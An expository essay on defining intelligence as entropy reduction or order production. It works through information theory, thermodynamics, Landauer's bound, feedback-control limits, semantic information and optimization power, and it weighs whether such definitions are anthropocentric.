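# Intelligence as the production of order, and the charge that definitions of intelligence are anthropocentric

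## The proposal, the objection and the concepts they use

Intelligence has no agreed definition, and for most of the twentieth century the people who tried to define it had humans in mind. *Defining intelligence*, Wolfram's short history of these attempts, begins with the psychologist Charles Spearman, who suggested in 1904 that a single general factor lies behind performance on all intellectual tasks. By the 1980s many psychologists thought instead that different tasks call for different kinds of intelligence. Researchers who asked whether animals are intelligent looked for tool use, planning, language and arithmetic, all things that people do well. The pioneers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly proposed testing for intelligence with mathematical problem solving or, in the Turing test, everyday conversation with a person.

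A smaller group of writers starts from physics. They define intelligence as the production of order in a world that tends towards disorder, and hold that the definition need not mention minds or brains. *The Nature of Intelligence* (2023) puts this most bluntly, claiming that processes that consume energy to decrease entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, are intelligence. It leads up to this claim with the example of hydrogen and oxygen combining into water. *A Theory of Intelligences* (2023) is more guarded. It calls a local reduction in entropy a "most bare-bones instantiation of intelligence" and adds that physical systems, unlike organisms, lack alternatives to pure reaction. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, starts from the fact that living things keep themselves ordered, and argues that doing so over time involves learning, acting and exploring, which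 together make a plausible definition of intelligence. Erden accepts that this blurs the line between intelligence and life, and thinks the blurring is useful. A related family of definitions leaves out physics but is also general, treating intelligence as success at many goals in many environments. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this idea its best-known mathematical form.

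These writers want a definition that fits cells, animals, machines and institutions. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* points out that tests designed for people are clearly inappropriate for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, goes further and calls the existing definitions anthropocentric (centred on human beings) and unsuited to comparing people with machines.

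The objection is that this definition may be too broad to distinguish intelligence from other things. A pond produces order when it freezes. If the pond counts as intelligent, the word no longer makes the distinction people use it to make. Excluding the pond requires a further condition, which may bring minds or human purposes back into the definition. Much depends on what "entropy" and "order" mean, and writers on the subject use both words in more than one sense.

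### Entropy as uncertainty

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave entropy its meaning in the theory of information. Shannon entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which state a system is in. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A state with probability p has a "surprise" of log₂(1/p), which is large when the state is improbable. The formula averages these surprises according to how often each state occurs. A fair coin has two outcomes with a surprise of one bit each, so its entropy is one bit per toss. Young gives the example of a coin that lands heads three times in four in *Entropy II*, a university lecture on computer security. Heads has a surprise of 0.415 bits and tails has a surprise of 2 bits, so the entropy is ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2, or about 0.811 bits. A coin that always lands heads has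 an entropy of zero.

The figure of 0.811 is also a limit on compression, because no code can record a long run of these tosses in fewer than 0.811 binary digits per toss on average. Getting below one digit per toss requires coding the tosses in groups. For example, a code could use 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. It would average 27 digits for every 16 pairs, or 0.84 per toss, which is close to the limit.

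Entropy in this sense depends on how a system is described and what somebody knows about it. A well-shuffled pack of 52 cards has an entropy of about 226 bits for a player who has not looked at it. The same pack has zero entropy for a player who has written down the sequence. Calling the pack ordered therefore means little without specifying a description. For the physical definitions, order has to mean low entropy relative to a stated description of the system.

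### Entropy in physics

Thermodynamic entropy, the older idea, measures how many microscopic arrangements could underlie one visible state. The molecules in a litre of air could have an enormous number of different combinations of positions and speeds at the same temperature and pressure. If there are Ω such arrangements, all equally likely, the entropy is S = k ln Ω, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a pure number into joules per kelvin. Erden notes that Shannon's measure corresponds to the physical one when the arrangements are equally likely.

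Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total thermodynamic entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, does not decrease. This is largely because disordered states correspond to vastly more arrangements of a system's parts than ordered states do, so a system that moves randomly among these arrangements almost always ends up disordered.

An open system, which exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings, can become more ordered, provided that the surroundings gain at least as much entropy as the system loses. When a gram of water freezes at 0 °C, it gives off about 334 joules of heat. The change in entropy is the heat divided by the absolute temperature, so the water loses 334/273, or about 1.22 joules per kelvin. If the air around it is at −10 °C, the air gains 334/263, or about 1.27 joules per kelvin. The ice is more ordered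 than the water was, but total entropy has risen by about 0.05 joules per kelvin. Organisms also maintain their order by increasing the entropy of their surroundings, using energy from food or sunlight. *The Nature of Intelligence* supposes that order-making processes balance the second law, so that the entropy of the universe stays constant. This contradicts the law, and no order-making process requires it.

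The ice example also shows that the result depends on which entropy a definition uses. In bits, the gram of water loses about 10²³ on freezing, while a person who sorts a shuffled pack of cards removes 226. If intelligence were measured by the physical entropy removed from an object, the puddle would score more than 10²⁰ times higher than the card sorter. Erden's version avoids this comparison because it uses Shannon entropy, specifically how surprising an organism's observations are, given its internal model of the world. That quantity can fall while other entropies rise. In Erden's example, genetic diversification may increase the internal entropy of the living world and still make the environment less surprising to life as a whole. Two writers who both say that intelligence lowers entropy may therefore mean different quantities.

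### Crystal, gas and cell

Shannon entropy applies to a set of possible states, each with a probability. The corresponding idea for a single object, such as a string of digits, is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a one-line instruction to repeat "01" prints them all. A million digits recorded from tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself. There are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length, so fewer than one such string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

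The length depends on the reference machine, the universal computer on which the program runs, but changing the machine changes the length by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the object. No general procedure can calculate the length for every object, so researchers use estimates such as the size of a compressed file. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless bases a measure of intelligence on description length. The measure is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's description. A lookup table scores low because it needs a separate entry for every answer.

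People who speak of order may mean low entropy, complexity or functional organisation, and a crystal, a gas and a living cell rank differently on each. The crystal has the lowest entropy, because its atoms sit in a lattice and comparatively few arrangements fit its visible state. The gas has the highest, and the cell, which is mostly liquid water, falls in between. The crystal also has the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, because one small unit and an instruction to repeat it describe nearly the whole thing. The gas has the highest for the same number of atoms, because a full list of its molecules' positions has almost no regularity that a program could use to shorten it. The cell ranks first in functional organisation, which neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity measures. Its membranes, enzymes and genes work together to keep it alive, and most rearrangements of the same molecules would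 not.

Su (2022), in *An Entropy-based Measure of Intelligence Degree of System Structures*, tries to do better, starting from the question whether a rock or an *E. coli* bacterium is smarter. Su's measure multiplies two quantities:

D = h × (1 − B/B₀)

Here h, between 0 and 1, is the variety of final states that a system reaches from different starting points. B is the thermodynamic entropy the system settles into when its particles are subject to random thermal motion, and B₀ is the entropy the same particles would have without any interaction. An ideal gas has the greatest possible variety (h = 1) but makes no order (B = B₀), so it scores 0. An ideal solid makes perfect order (B = 0) but has only one final state (h = 0), so it also scores 0. These scores match the intuition that neither is intelligent, but they follow by construction, because the formula multiplies variety by order and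 gives 0 whenever either is 0. Su writes of "purposeful order", but the formula doesn't measure whether the final states are useful to the system, so a varied and orderly system with no function could score well.

### What makes a definition anthropocentric

A definition is anthropocentric if it uses human bodies, tasks, goals or performance as its standard without justification. The charge of anthropocentrism therefore covers several complaints, and one may apply to a definition when the others don't.

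The complaint may concern substrate, the material a system consists of. A definition that requires neurons rules out other candidates without examining what they do. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* instead requires that the same computation receive the same value on paper, in silicon or in neural tissue. The complaint may be weaker when a physical requirement is supported by an argument. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Chen cites, held that AI systems cannot be genuinely intelligent because intelligence needs a body. He may have been mistaken, but he gave reasons for requiring one.

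In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to the idea that general intelligence means success at the tasks and in the environments that people favour. Humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all human plans fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that a dolphin that blamed people for these failures would be as unfair as people who blame a language model for doing nothing in a desert without a power source.

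Goals can enter a definition less visibly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", without specifying whose interest determines which domains count. McCane (2026) observes in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* that even Legg and Hutter's measure, which averages over all computable environments, depends on a reward that someone specifies from outside.

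Finally, human performance may supply the scale. An IQ score measures how far a person is from the average of other people who took the test. Chen points out that for an AI system a rise from 50 to 55 might be a large improvement, even though it looks trivial on a scale fitted to the human distribution. The term "human-level AI" also makes humans the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes are not the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence too. A researcher who gives a language model an IQ test no longer requires neurons for intelligence, but still uses human tasks and a human scale.

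Talk of a human level also assumes that intelligence has a single scale. A scalar measure gives each system one number, so any two systems can be ranked. A capability profile gives a separate score for each ability and has no rule for combining them. Suppose one system scores 9 at language and 2 at navigation, and another scores 5 at both. Adding the scores puts the first system ahead, 11 to 10, but multiplying them puts the second ahead, 25 to 18. The profile alone does not settle which is more intelligent, because it ranks two systems only when one is at least as good as the other at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every way of weighting the abilities has an equally plausible rival that gives a very different result. If they are right, replacing the human scale with a neutral one would not remove the arbitrariness.

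### Carnap's criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar confusion over the word "probability". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he used the term "explication" for the task of replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact scientific one. He thought this task has no strictly right answer, only more and less satisfactory ones, and he gave four criteria for judging them: similarity to the old use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen applies these criteria to intelligence, following an earlier proposal by the AI researcher Pei Wang.

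Similarity requires that the new concept can replace the old one in most cases. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which would be exact and simple but would fail this requirement. Carnap allowed considerable differences between the two concepts. The everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals, and zoologists were right to adopt a narrower concept because it served their science better. A defender of the order-making definition can appeal to this precedent, although that definition greatly widens the concept of intelligence, to include freezing water, rather than narrowing it.

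Exactness requires that the rules for using a concept be clear enough to connect it with the rest of science. Chen adds that the words in a definition of intelligence must mean the same thing for people and for machines. "Memory" fails this requirement because one can add memory to a computer but not to a person. "Order" may fail for the same reason if it means a lattice when applied to a crystal and working parts when applied to a cell.

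A fruitful concept is one that helps scientists state general laws, as temperature does. Nobody can tell in advance which concepts will be fruitful, so Chen instead checks whether researchers can test a definition with reasonable resources and whether results in the test carry over to performance in the world. IQ tests do well on both counts for humans, but engineers have built programs specifically to solve IQ problems, and a high score from such a program is little evidence of what else it can do.

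Simplicity comes last, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that are about equally fruitful. Chen requires that a definition not be seriously deficient in any of the four criteria, which gives simplicity more weight than Carnap did. The criteria also conflict with one another. *Working Definition*, a chapter on Carnap's method, observes that a more exact and simple definition is often less similar to the ordinary word, while a theory that kept to everyday usage would be too uncertain to be fruitful.

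Carnap concluded that people had been using "probability" for two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covers both. If "intelligence" is like that, a physicist who means producing order and a psychologist who means solving problems could each have a satisfactory definition, and neither would be a correction of the other.

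## How a system makes order, and which order counts

The idea that intelligence makes order grew out of an idea about life. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how an organism avoids the uniform, inert state that other matter reaches when left alone. He answered that it feeds on "negative entropy", taking in orderly matter as food and giving off heat and waste. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) cites an estimate that, of all the ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium, roughly one in 2 to the power of 46 million makes a living one. Going from an arbitrary arrangement to a living one therefore removes about 46 million bits of entropy.

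Schrödinger was writing about life, though, and moss keeps itself alive but no one calls it intelligent. Later writers had to extend his account from life to intelligence, and they did so in different ways.

### From life to intelligence

The learning, acting and exploring in Erden's definition come from the free-energy principle, which holds that an organism stays ordered by keeping its observations unsurprising. It can learn by changing its internal model to fit its observations, act to make its observations fit the model, or explore to find observations that will improve the model later. The model includes an expectation that the organism will be in states that are good for it. Preferences enter through action, because the organism acts to make this expectation true.

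Erden also asks whether evolution itself is intelligent. Every living thing keeps its own entropy low, and the entropies of independent systems add up, so the living part of the biosphere keeps its entropy low too. Evolution governs that part of the biosphere, so on this argument evolution may count as intelligent. Erden calls the argument speculative and lets the reader decide. Its last step is the doubtful one, because a process can produce things that learn and explore without doing either itself.

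Kovach (2014), in *The Computational Theory of Intelligence*, describes intelligence as a process that stores events, predicts new ones and corrects itself when its predictions fail. As the process learns, it becomes more certain which output belongs to each input, and the entropy of its outputs falls towards zero. The entropy of everything else must rise by at least as much, and Kovach concludes that intelligence minimizes entropy locally and maximizes it globally. The claim about global maximization goes beyond the second law, which requires only that total entropy not fall. Kovach regards the entropy condition as necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, and notes that a system could satisfy the definitions by memorizing an arbitrary but consistent set of answers.

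Su's measure of intelligence multiplies the variety of a system's final states by the amount of order the system makes. Su considers *n* agents that repeatedly move to the average position of the agents they are linked to. If the links are fixed and connect the whole group, all the agents end up in one place, and the variety is at most 1/*n* of the maximum. If each agent instead averages with whichever agents are nearby, the group can settle into several clusters, so the variety is greater. Su finds that both arrangements make the same amount of order under random noise, and therefore ranks the local arrangement as more intelligent.

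This comparison is flawed because Su calculates the variety without noise, but noise eventually brings the locally linked agents together and makes them as orderly as the others. A real group would not show the several clusters and the near-agreement at the same time. The measure also gives zero to pure negative feedback, the principle behind a thermostat, because negative feedback brings every starting state to the same end. Su infers that an intelligent structure needs both positive and negative feedback.

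In Scientific American's *The Information of Intelligence*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf proposes comparing the information in a species' genes with the lasting information it creates outside them. Shakespeare's 37 plays, for example, contain 835,997 words, and none of those word sequences was in his DNA. A termite colony can build an intricate nest that survives as rock for tens of millions of years, but Scharf expects its information content to be very different from that of the plays. He offers all this as a working hypothesis.

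Scharf's figures allow a rough check. At two bits per base pair and 3.2 billion base pairs per genome, the genomes of 7.5 billion people come to about 6 × 10¹⁸ bytes. Scharf puts the output of people's devices at 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes a day, which would exceed that total in under three days. Both figures overstate the information involved, since human genomes are nearly identical and much of what devices record is duplicated or soon deleted. The larger problem is that more information does not mean more order. A gas takes more information to describe than a crystal does, so Scharf's measure could rise where a measure of low entropy would fall.

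### What it costs to remove a bit

A puzzle that James Clerk Maxwell posed in 1867 led physicists to work out how a system can use knowledge to make order. Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called Maxwell's demon, that guards a door between two chambers of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber warms and the other cools without anyone doing work on the gas, so total entropy appears to fall.

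In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box that stays at the temperature of its surroundings. His engine works as follows:

1. The operator slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on one side.
2. The operator finds out which side the molecule is on. This is one bit of information, because the two sides are equally likely.
3. The operator attaches a weight so that the partition, now acting as a piston, will lift it when the molecule pushes the partition towards the empty side.
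4. The molecule pushes the piston to the end of the box. It draws heat from the surroundings as it does so and turns it into work, up to a maximum of kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature.
5. The operator removes the partition, and the box is as it was at the start.

The engine seems to turn heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids. The only thing left over is the operator's record of where the molecule was. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing such a record releases heat. Before erasure the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one standard state. Its entropy has fallen by one bit, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which means they receive at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Charles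 Bennett later used this result to explain the demon. An operator who wants to run the engine repeatedly must keep clearing the memory, and that uses up all the work the engine has gained.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert state the general rule that lowering a system's entropy by *n* bits, in surroundings at temperature T, must release at least *n*kT ln 2 of heat. Removing the 46 million bits that separate a living *E. coli* from an arbitrary heap of its atoms would therefore release at least 0.13 trillionths of a joule, and actual bacteria use far more energy than that.

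The rule sets the minimum energy a bit requires but doesn't limit the benefit it can bring. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a little information about where to find a large source of energy, or about a danger to avoid, can bring a benefit of any size.

### How much order sensing can add

Maxwell's demon makes order by observing a system and then acting on it. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd ask how much the observation can contribute, and compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller, such as a hand brake, acts without sensing the system's state, while a closed-loop controller senses the state and chooses its action based on it.

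They measure what the sensor provides by its mutual information with the system, which is the average amount by which a reading reduces uncertainty about the system's state. If X is the state and C is the controller's reading, this is

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

where H(X|C) is the average entropy that remains once the reading is known. The theorem is then

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy that a controller removes with sensing. The first term on the right is the most it could remove with any single action chosen without sensing, whatever the starting uncertainty. Each bit of information therefore adds at most one further bit of order, which is why Touchette and Lloyd call feedback control essentially a zero-sum game.

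Touchette and Lloyd's proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* shows why. Once the sensor has given its reading, the controller is in the same position as a blind controller that faces less uncertainty, on average H(X) − I(X;C) bits. Its next action can remove at most ΔH(open) of that, which is by definition the most any blind action can remove. Someone who never saw the reading is, on average, at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who did. The final entropy is therefore at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH(open), and rearranging gives the theorem.

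Their simplest example is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that may only keep it or flip it. Acting blindly is useless, because a flipped fair bit is still a fair bit, with an entropy of 1. A controller with a perfect sensor can flip the bit whenever it reads 1, so the bit always ends up as 0 and its entropy falls to zero. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends up as 1 in 10% of cases. The entropy left is then

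0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

so the controller has removed 0.53 bits. The information in the sensor's reading is also 0.53 bits, and the controller has done as well as the theorem allows. The same calculation for other sensors gives the following results.

| How often the sensor is wrong | Information gathered | Entropy removed | Final state of the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
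| Never | 1 bit | 1 bit | Always 0 |
| 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 in 90% of cases |
| 50% of the time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 or 1 equally often |
| Always | 1 bit | 1 bit | Always 1 |

In the last row, the controller follows a rule designed to produce 0 but produces 1 every time. It still removes as much entropy as the controller with a perfect sensor, because entropy depends on how predictable the final state is, not on whether it is the right one.

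The theorem sets an upper limit, and a controller can fall well short of it. Suppose the bit is already 0 in 90% of cases and the sensor is again wrong 10% of the time. The reading now carries about 0.21 bits of information. A controller that always acts on the reading will still leave the bit as 1 in 10% of cases, as often as before, so it removes no entropy.

Touchette and Lloyd give a better example of wasted information, in which a controller corrects the position of an object using a noisy sensor. If the noise varies as much as the object's position, the sensor supplies half a bit of information. A controller that corrects for all of the measured error removes no entropy, because it replaces the original uncertainty with the sensor's noise. A controller that corrects for half of the measured error removes half a bit of entropy. The two receive the same information and differ only in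 how far they rely on it. How well a controller uses its information comes closer to what people mean by intelligence than the amount of entropy it removes. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the entropy it removes beyond what blind control achieves, divided by the information it gathers. The first controller's efficiency is zero and the second's is one.

Some systems also become more disordered at every step. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between starting points grow rapidly, and so does uncertainty about the state. Touchette and Lloyd use the logistic map as an example, a simple equation whose values jump unpredictably between 0 and 1. If every available action adds at least λ bits of uncertainty per step, a controller must gather at least λ bits of information per step to keep the entropy from rising. A blind controller gathers no information, so it cannot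 prevent the rise.

The theorem has had some influence in engineering. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that physicists have obtained a similar bound on physical entropy for a controller that acts repeatedly. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies the approach to reducing drag in turbulent flow. It describes the bound as the information gathered alone, which is correct only where blind action removes no entropy.

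The omitted term is the important one for a definition of intelligence. If the controller of the fair bit can also reset the bit to 0, whatever its value, it can remove the whole bit of entropy without a sensor. Touchette and Lloyd say that the controller in their example needed information only because its actions could not discard any. Resetting the bit is Landauer's erasure, which releases 2.9 zeptojoules of heat but requires no knowledge of the bit's value. An observer who sees only that the bit's entropy has fallen from one to zero cannot tell whether the controller sensed anything, so a fall in entropy is not, on its own, evidence of intelligence.

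### Crystals, hurricanes, flames and refrigerators

Many natural systems produce order blindly. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) lists crystals, hurricanes, flames and chemical systems driven by a supply of energy, all of which build or maintain order locally. A crystal forms because its molecules give off heat as they lock into place. A hurricane keeps its shape for days by moving heat from warm ocean to cold upper air, and a flame does so for as long as its fuel lasts. A refrigerator also produces order when it turns water into ice. If making order is intelligence, all of these systems are intelligent.

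A proponent can accept this conclusion, as *The Nature of Intelligence* does for hydrogen and oxygen combining into water. It is not absurd for very simple things to score slightly above zero. But if the score is the amount of physical entropy removed, these things would score far above people, just as the freezing puddle outscored the card sorter. The objection therefore applies to the whole ranking, not only to a few borderline cases. Kovach answers that lowering entropy is necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, which avoids the ranking but leaves the definition incomplete.

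Touchette and Lloyd's theorem suggests a way to finish it. A controller that removes more entropy than any blind action could must have gathered at least as much information as the difference. One could therefore count only that excess as intelligence. The freezing water and the flame would score zero, since nothing they do depends on sensing. The refrigerator's cooling system would also score zero, but its thermostat would score a little above zero, because it reads the temperature and switches the compressor on or off accordingly.

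The excess depends on which blind actions are allowed. A controller that reads the fair bit and flips it when necessary has an excess of one bit if the only blind actions are keeping and flipping. If "reset to 0" is also allowed, the same behaviour has an excess of zero, because that blind action already removes all the uncertainty. The excess also doesn't penalise a controller whose sensor is always wrong, which reliably produces the wrong result and scores as high as one that produces the right result. To deal with that case, a definition has to specify what the order is for.

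### A filter for useful structure

Several writers have tried to do this by counting only the information that is useful to the system that holds it. The first filter is prediction. Djordjevic draws on a 2012 result by the physicist Susanne Still and her colleagues about a system driven by a changing signal. The system's state holds some information about the signal's current value, and part of that information also helps to predict the next value. The rest is non-predictive, and the system wastes at least kT ln 2 of energy for each bit of it. For example, if a system at 300 kelvin holds three bits about the current signal and only one helps to predict the next value, the system must waste at least 5.7 zeptojoules on the other two.

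This gives a physical reason not to count every stored bit as intelligence, since memory that doesn't help with prediction wastes energy. But it does not separate useful predictions from useless ones. A device that perfectly predicted the flickering of a distant lamp would waste no energy on non-predictive memory, even if the lamp had no effect on what the device did. Djordjevic accepts that prediction is not enough and that a system must also be able to act on what it has learned.

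Kolchinsky and Wolpert set a stricter condition. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. To measure it, they compare the actual system with a hypothetical one in which they scramble the connection between system and environment. They measure the system's viability, meaning its degree of continued existence, as the negative Shannon entropy of its state, so lower entropy means higher viability. If scrambling lowers viability some time later, the lost information was helping keep the system in existence.

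They give three examples. Moving rocks from one field to another doesn't change how many will crumble into dust within a year, so a rock's information about its surroundings has almost no value to it. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy, but if it were moved to another stretch of warm sea under cold air, it would be much the same an hour later, so its information has almost no value either. But a bird's memories of where it hid food for the winter are valuable to it. In a strange forest those memories would be useless, and the bird would be more likely to die within the year.

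The test therefore counts the bird but not the hurricane, a distinction that entropy reduction alone could not make. It can also give a negative result, as it would for a mutant bacterium that sensed the direction of food and swam the other way, because the bacterium would live longer if it sensed nothing.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also separate the useful part of a system's information from the rest. Suppose an animal knows which of two equally likely places contains food, and also holds 1,000 bits about its surroundings that have no effect on its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits would harm the animal without showing which bits mattered. They therefore try many partial scramblings, each blurring some distinctions between states of the environment and keeping others. The scrambling that destroys the most information without reducing viability leaves exactly one bit, the location of the food.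 The animal therefore has one bit of semantic information, and just under 0.1% of what it knows is useful for its survival.

### Intelligence per joule

Another group of measures divides what a system achieves by the energy it uses. Djordjevic surveys several recent ones. Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring the structure a system has learned per joule and its capacity to control its future per joule. Fagan divides goal-directed work by the information a system irreversibly uses up. Perrier compares power consumption with a score for behaviour.

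These measures would help someone choose between two machines that do the same job, but they do not settle what should be divided by energy. Perrier's measure has to take its score for behaviour from elsewhere, so any dispute about that score also applies to the ratio. Efficiency also differs from ability. A pocket calculator may use far less energy per correct sum than a mathematician, but few people would call it more intelligent for that reason.

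Djordjevic himself proposes to measure intelligence by useful structure, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He founded a company that develops AI infrastructure tools, but he states that it had no part in the work. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system with limited resources to acquire, compress and use structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments. He measures three quantities and declines to combine them into one score.

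The first is adaptive reach, A, which is the probability that the system achieves its goal or stays viable, averaged over a chosen set of environments. The second is the stock of useful internal structure:

C = I(M; Z | H)

Here M is the system's internal state, H is the record of what it has sensed and done, and Z is the future features of the environment that matter for its survival or its goal. C is thus the information that the internal state gives about those features beyond what the record already shows. The third quantity is acquisition efficiency, the increase in C divided by the energy the system dissipates while learning. A fully trained system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, so Djordjevic does not use efficiency alone as a measure of intelligence.

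In the second formula, C is zero if H is everything the system has ever sensed and done and the system learned all it knows from that experience, because M then adds nothing to H. The formula gives a sensible answer only if H covers only the current episode and M also contains knowledge from earlier ones. Djordjevic seems to intend this, but he also describes H as the history up to the present. Researchers would have to decide where the episode begins before they could measure C.

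Djordjevic demonstrates the measures with a small example. An agent observes two random bits, *z* and *n*, and the right action depends only on *z*. One agent learns the rule and stores only *z*. Another memorizes the right action for every combination and stores both bits. A third stores only *n*. Each agent trains for eight episodes. Djordjevic counts two erasures per episode for the agents that store one bit and three for the agent that stores both, and assigns each erasure Landauer's minimum energy.

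| Agent | Bits stored | Useful structure | Energy dissipated (in units of kT ln 2) | Efficiency (bits per unit) | Adaptive reach | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 bit | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Memorizer | 2 | 1 bit | 24 | 0.0417 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Noise memorizer | 1 | 0 bits | 16 | 0 | 0.00 | 50% |

Ranking the systems by total stored information would put the memorizer first, and ranking them by training accuracy would put it level with the rule learner. Adaptive reach separates the two because Djordjevic calculates it over 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant bits, where the memorizer often fails. The noise memorizer uses as much energy as the rule learner, but what it stores is worthless, so it scores zero on the useful-structure measure.

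The example illustrates the definition but is weak evidence for it. The rule learner is 50% more efficient than the memorizer only because Djordjevic assigned it two erasures and the memorizer three. As he acknowledges, the example has no earlier history, so the part of the formula that subtracts the record has no effect. The paper's only results come from this example, but he proposes proper tests. Among systems trained on the same hardware, estimates of useful structure should predict success at new tasks better than size or energy use does, and adding irrelevant memory should raise total information without raising the scores. He says the opposite results would weaken his theory.

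### Useful for what?

The example also shows that the filter's ranking of the agents depends on which bit determines the right action. Djordjevic stipulated that it is *z*. Suppose it is *n* instead. The rule learner's useful structure drops from one bit to zero, the noise memorizer's rises from zero to one, and the memorizer's stays at one. The agents' internal states and the energy they dissipated are the same as before. A physicist who measured every atom of the three agents would have no reason to prefer the original ranking to the new one without knowing which bit mattered.

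Djordjevic concedes that the criterion of survival or success is a parameter of the framework and "not something derived from physics alone". He argues that other definitions also depend on someone's choice, because somebody has to pick the tasks and rewards for a measure of behaviour, and that his definition at least makes the choice explicit. This is a fair defence against rival definitions, but it means giving up the claim that intelligence can be defined by physics alone.

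Kolchinsky and Wolpert try harder to do without an external goal. They criticize theories that assign a system a goal, such as making money on the stock market, and then count information as meaningful if it serves that goal. They argue that such information is meaningful to the scientist who assigned the goal, not to the system. Continuing to exist looks like a goal of the system's own. But they also say that the scientist chooses how to measure viability. In the measure they chose, lower entropy means higher viability, though they admit that a system can have low entropy without being in a state in which it can maintain itself. A bird frozen solid, for example, has lower entropy than a living bird, so it has higher viability by their measure.

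They consider two alternatives. The first is the probability that the system is in a state in which it can maintain itself. This requires a list of those states, which nobody can write down even for *E. coli*. It would handle the frozen bird correctly, but only because a biologist had already decided which states count as being alive. The second is the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, which may be undefined for a system connected to both a hot body and a cold one, because there may be no equilibrium to measure from.

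Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that a viability function differs from an arbitrary goal because it applies to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and because staying in existence is nearly always necessary for achieving anything else. They also hope scientists will one day derive it from a system's own dynamics, for instance from the states it tends to return to. That would be a real advance, though a marble at the bottom of a bowl also returns to its place when someone pushes it.

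Survival also seems too narrow a criterion. A chess program's information about the position on the board makes no difference to whether the computer continues to exist, so none of it would count as semantic information. A salmon that swims upstream to spawn uses much information about its environment and then dies. Replacing survival with reproductive success can account for the salmon. Teleosemantics, an established theory, does roughly this. On this theory, a signal carries meaning if evolution favoured the response to it because of what the signal used to indicate. A small black spot means "fly" to a frog because frogs that snapped at such spots got fed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that the theory does not cover systems that did not evolve, such as synthetic organisms. The chess program would need to get its goal from its designers, and Djordjevic accepts that artificial systems may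 have to get their goals from outside.

A definition with such a criterion need not be anthropocentric. The survival of a bacterium is not a human purpose, and we can find out whether the bacterium's information helps it survive without comparing it with a person. However, the definition is no longer purely physical. Physics can supply the minimum energy needed to produce each bit of order and the most order that a given amount of sensing can add, but somebody must still say which outcomes are better. Optimization power, a measure from writing on AI, starts from such a ranking.

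## Measuring order as the improbability of outcomes

One way to judge which outcomes are better is to take a system's own preferences as given and ask how well it has satisfied them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) proposes a measure based on this idea, intended to apply to a person, a chess program or natural selection. It compares the outcome a system reached with what chance would have produced.

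### The chance of doing as well

The calculation has three steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences.
2. Find the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have come about without the system.
3. Take the logarithm of that probability to base 2 and change its sign.

The result is the system's optimization power, in bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

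*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such measures that Matt MacDermott posted in 2023, gives a simple example in which a system reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well by chance is one in four, and the optimization power is 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome would score 3 bits, and reaching the worst would score zero because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. A score of 20 bits means reaching a result at least as good as one that would occur by chance about once in a million tries.

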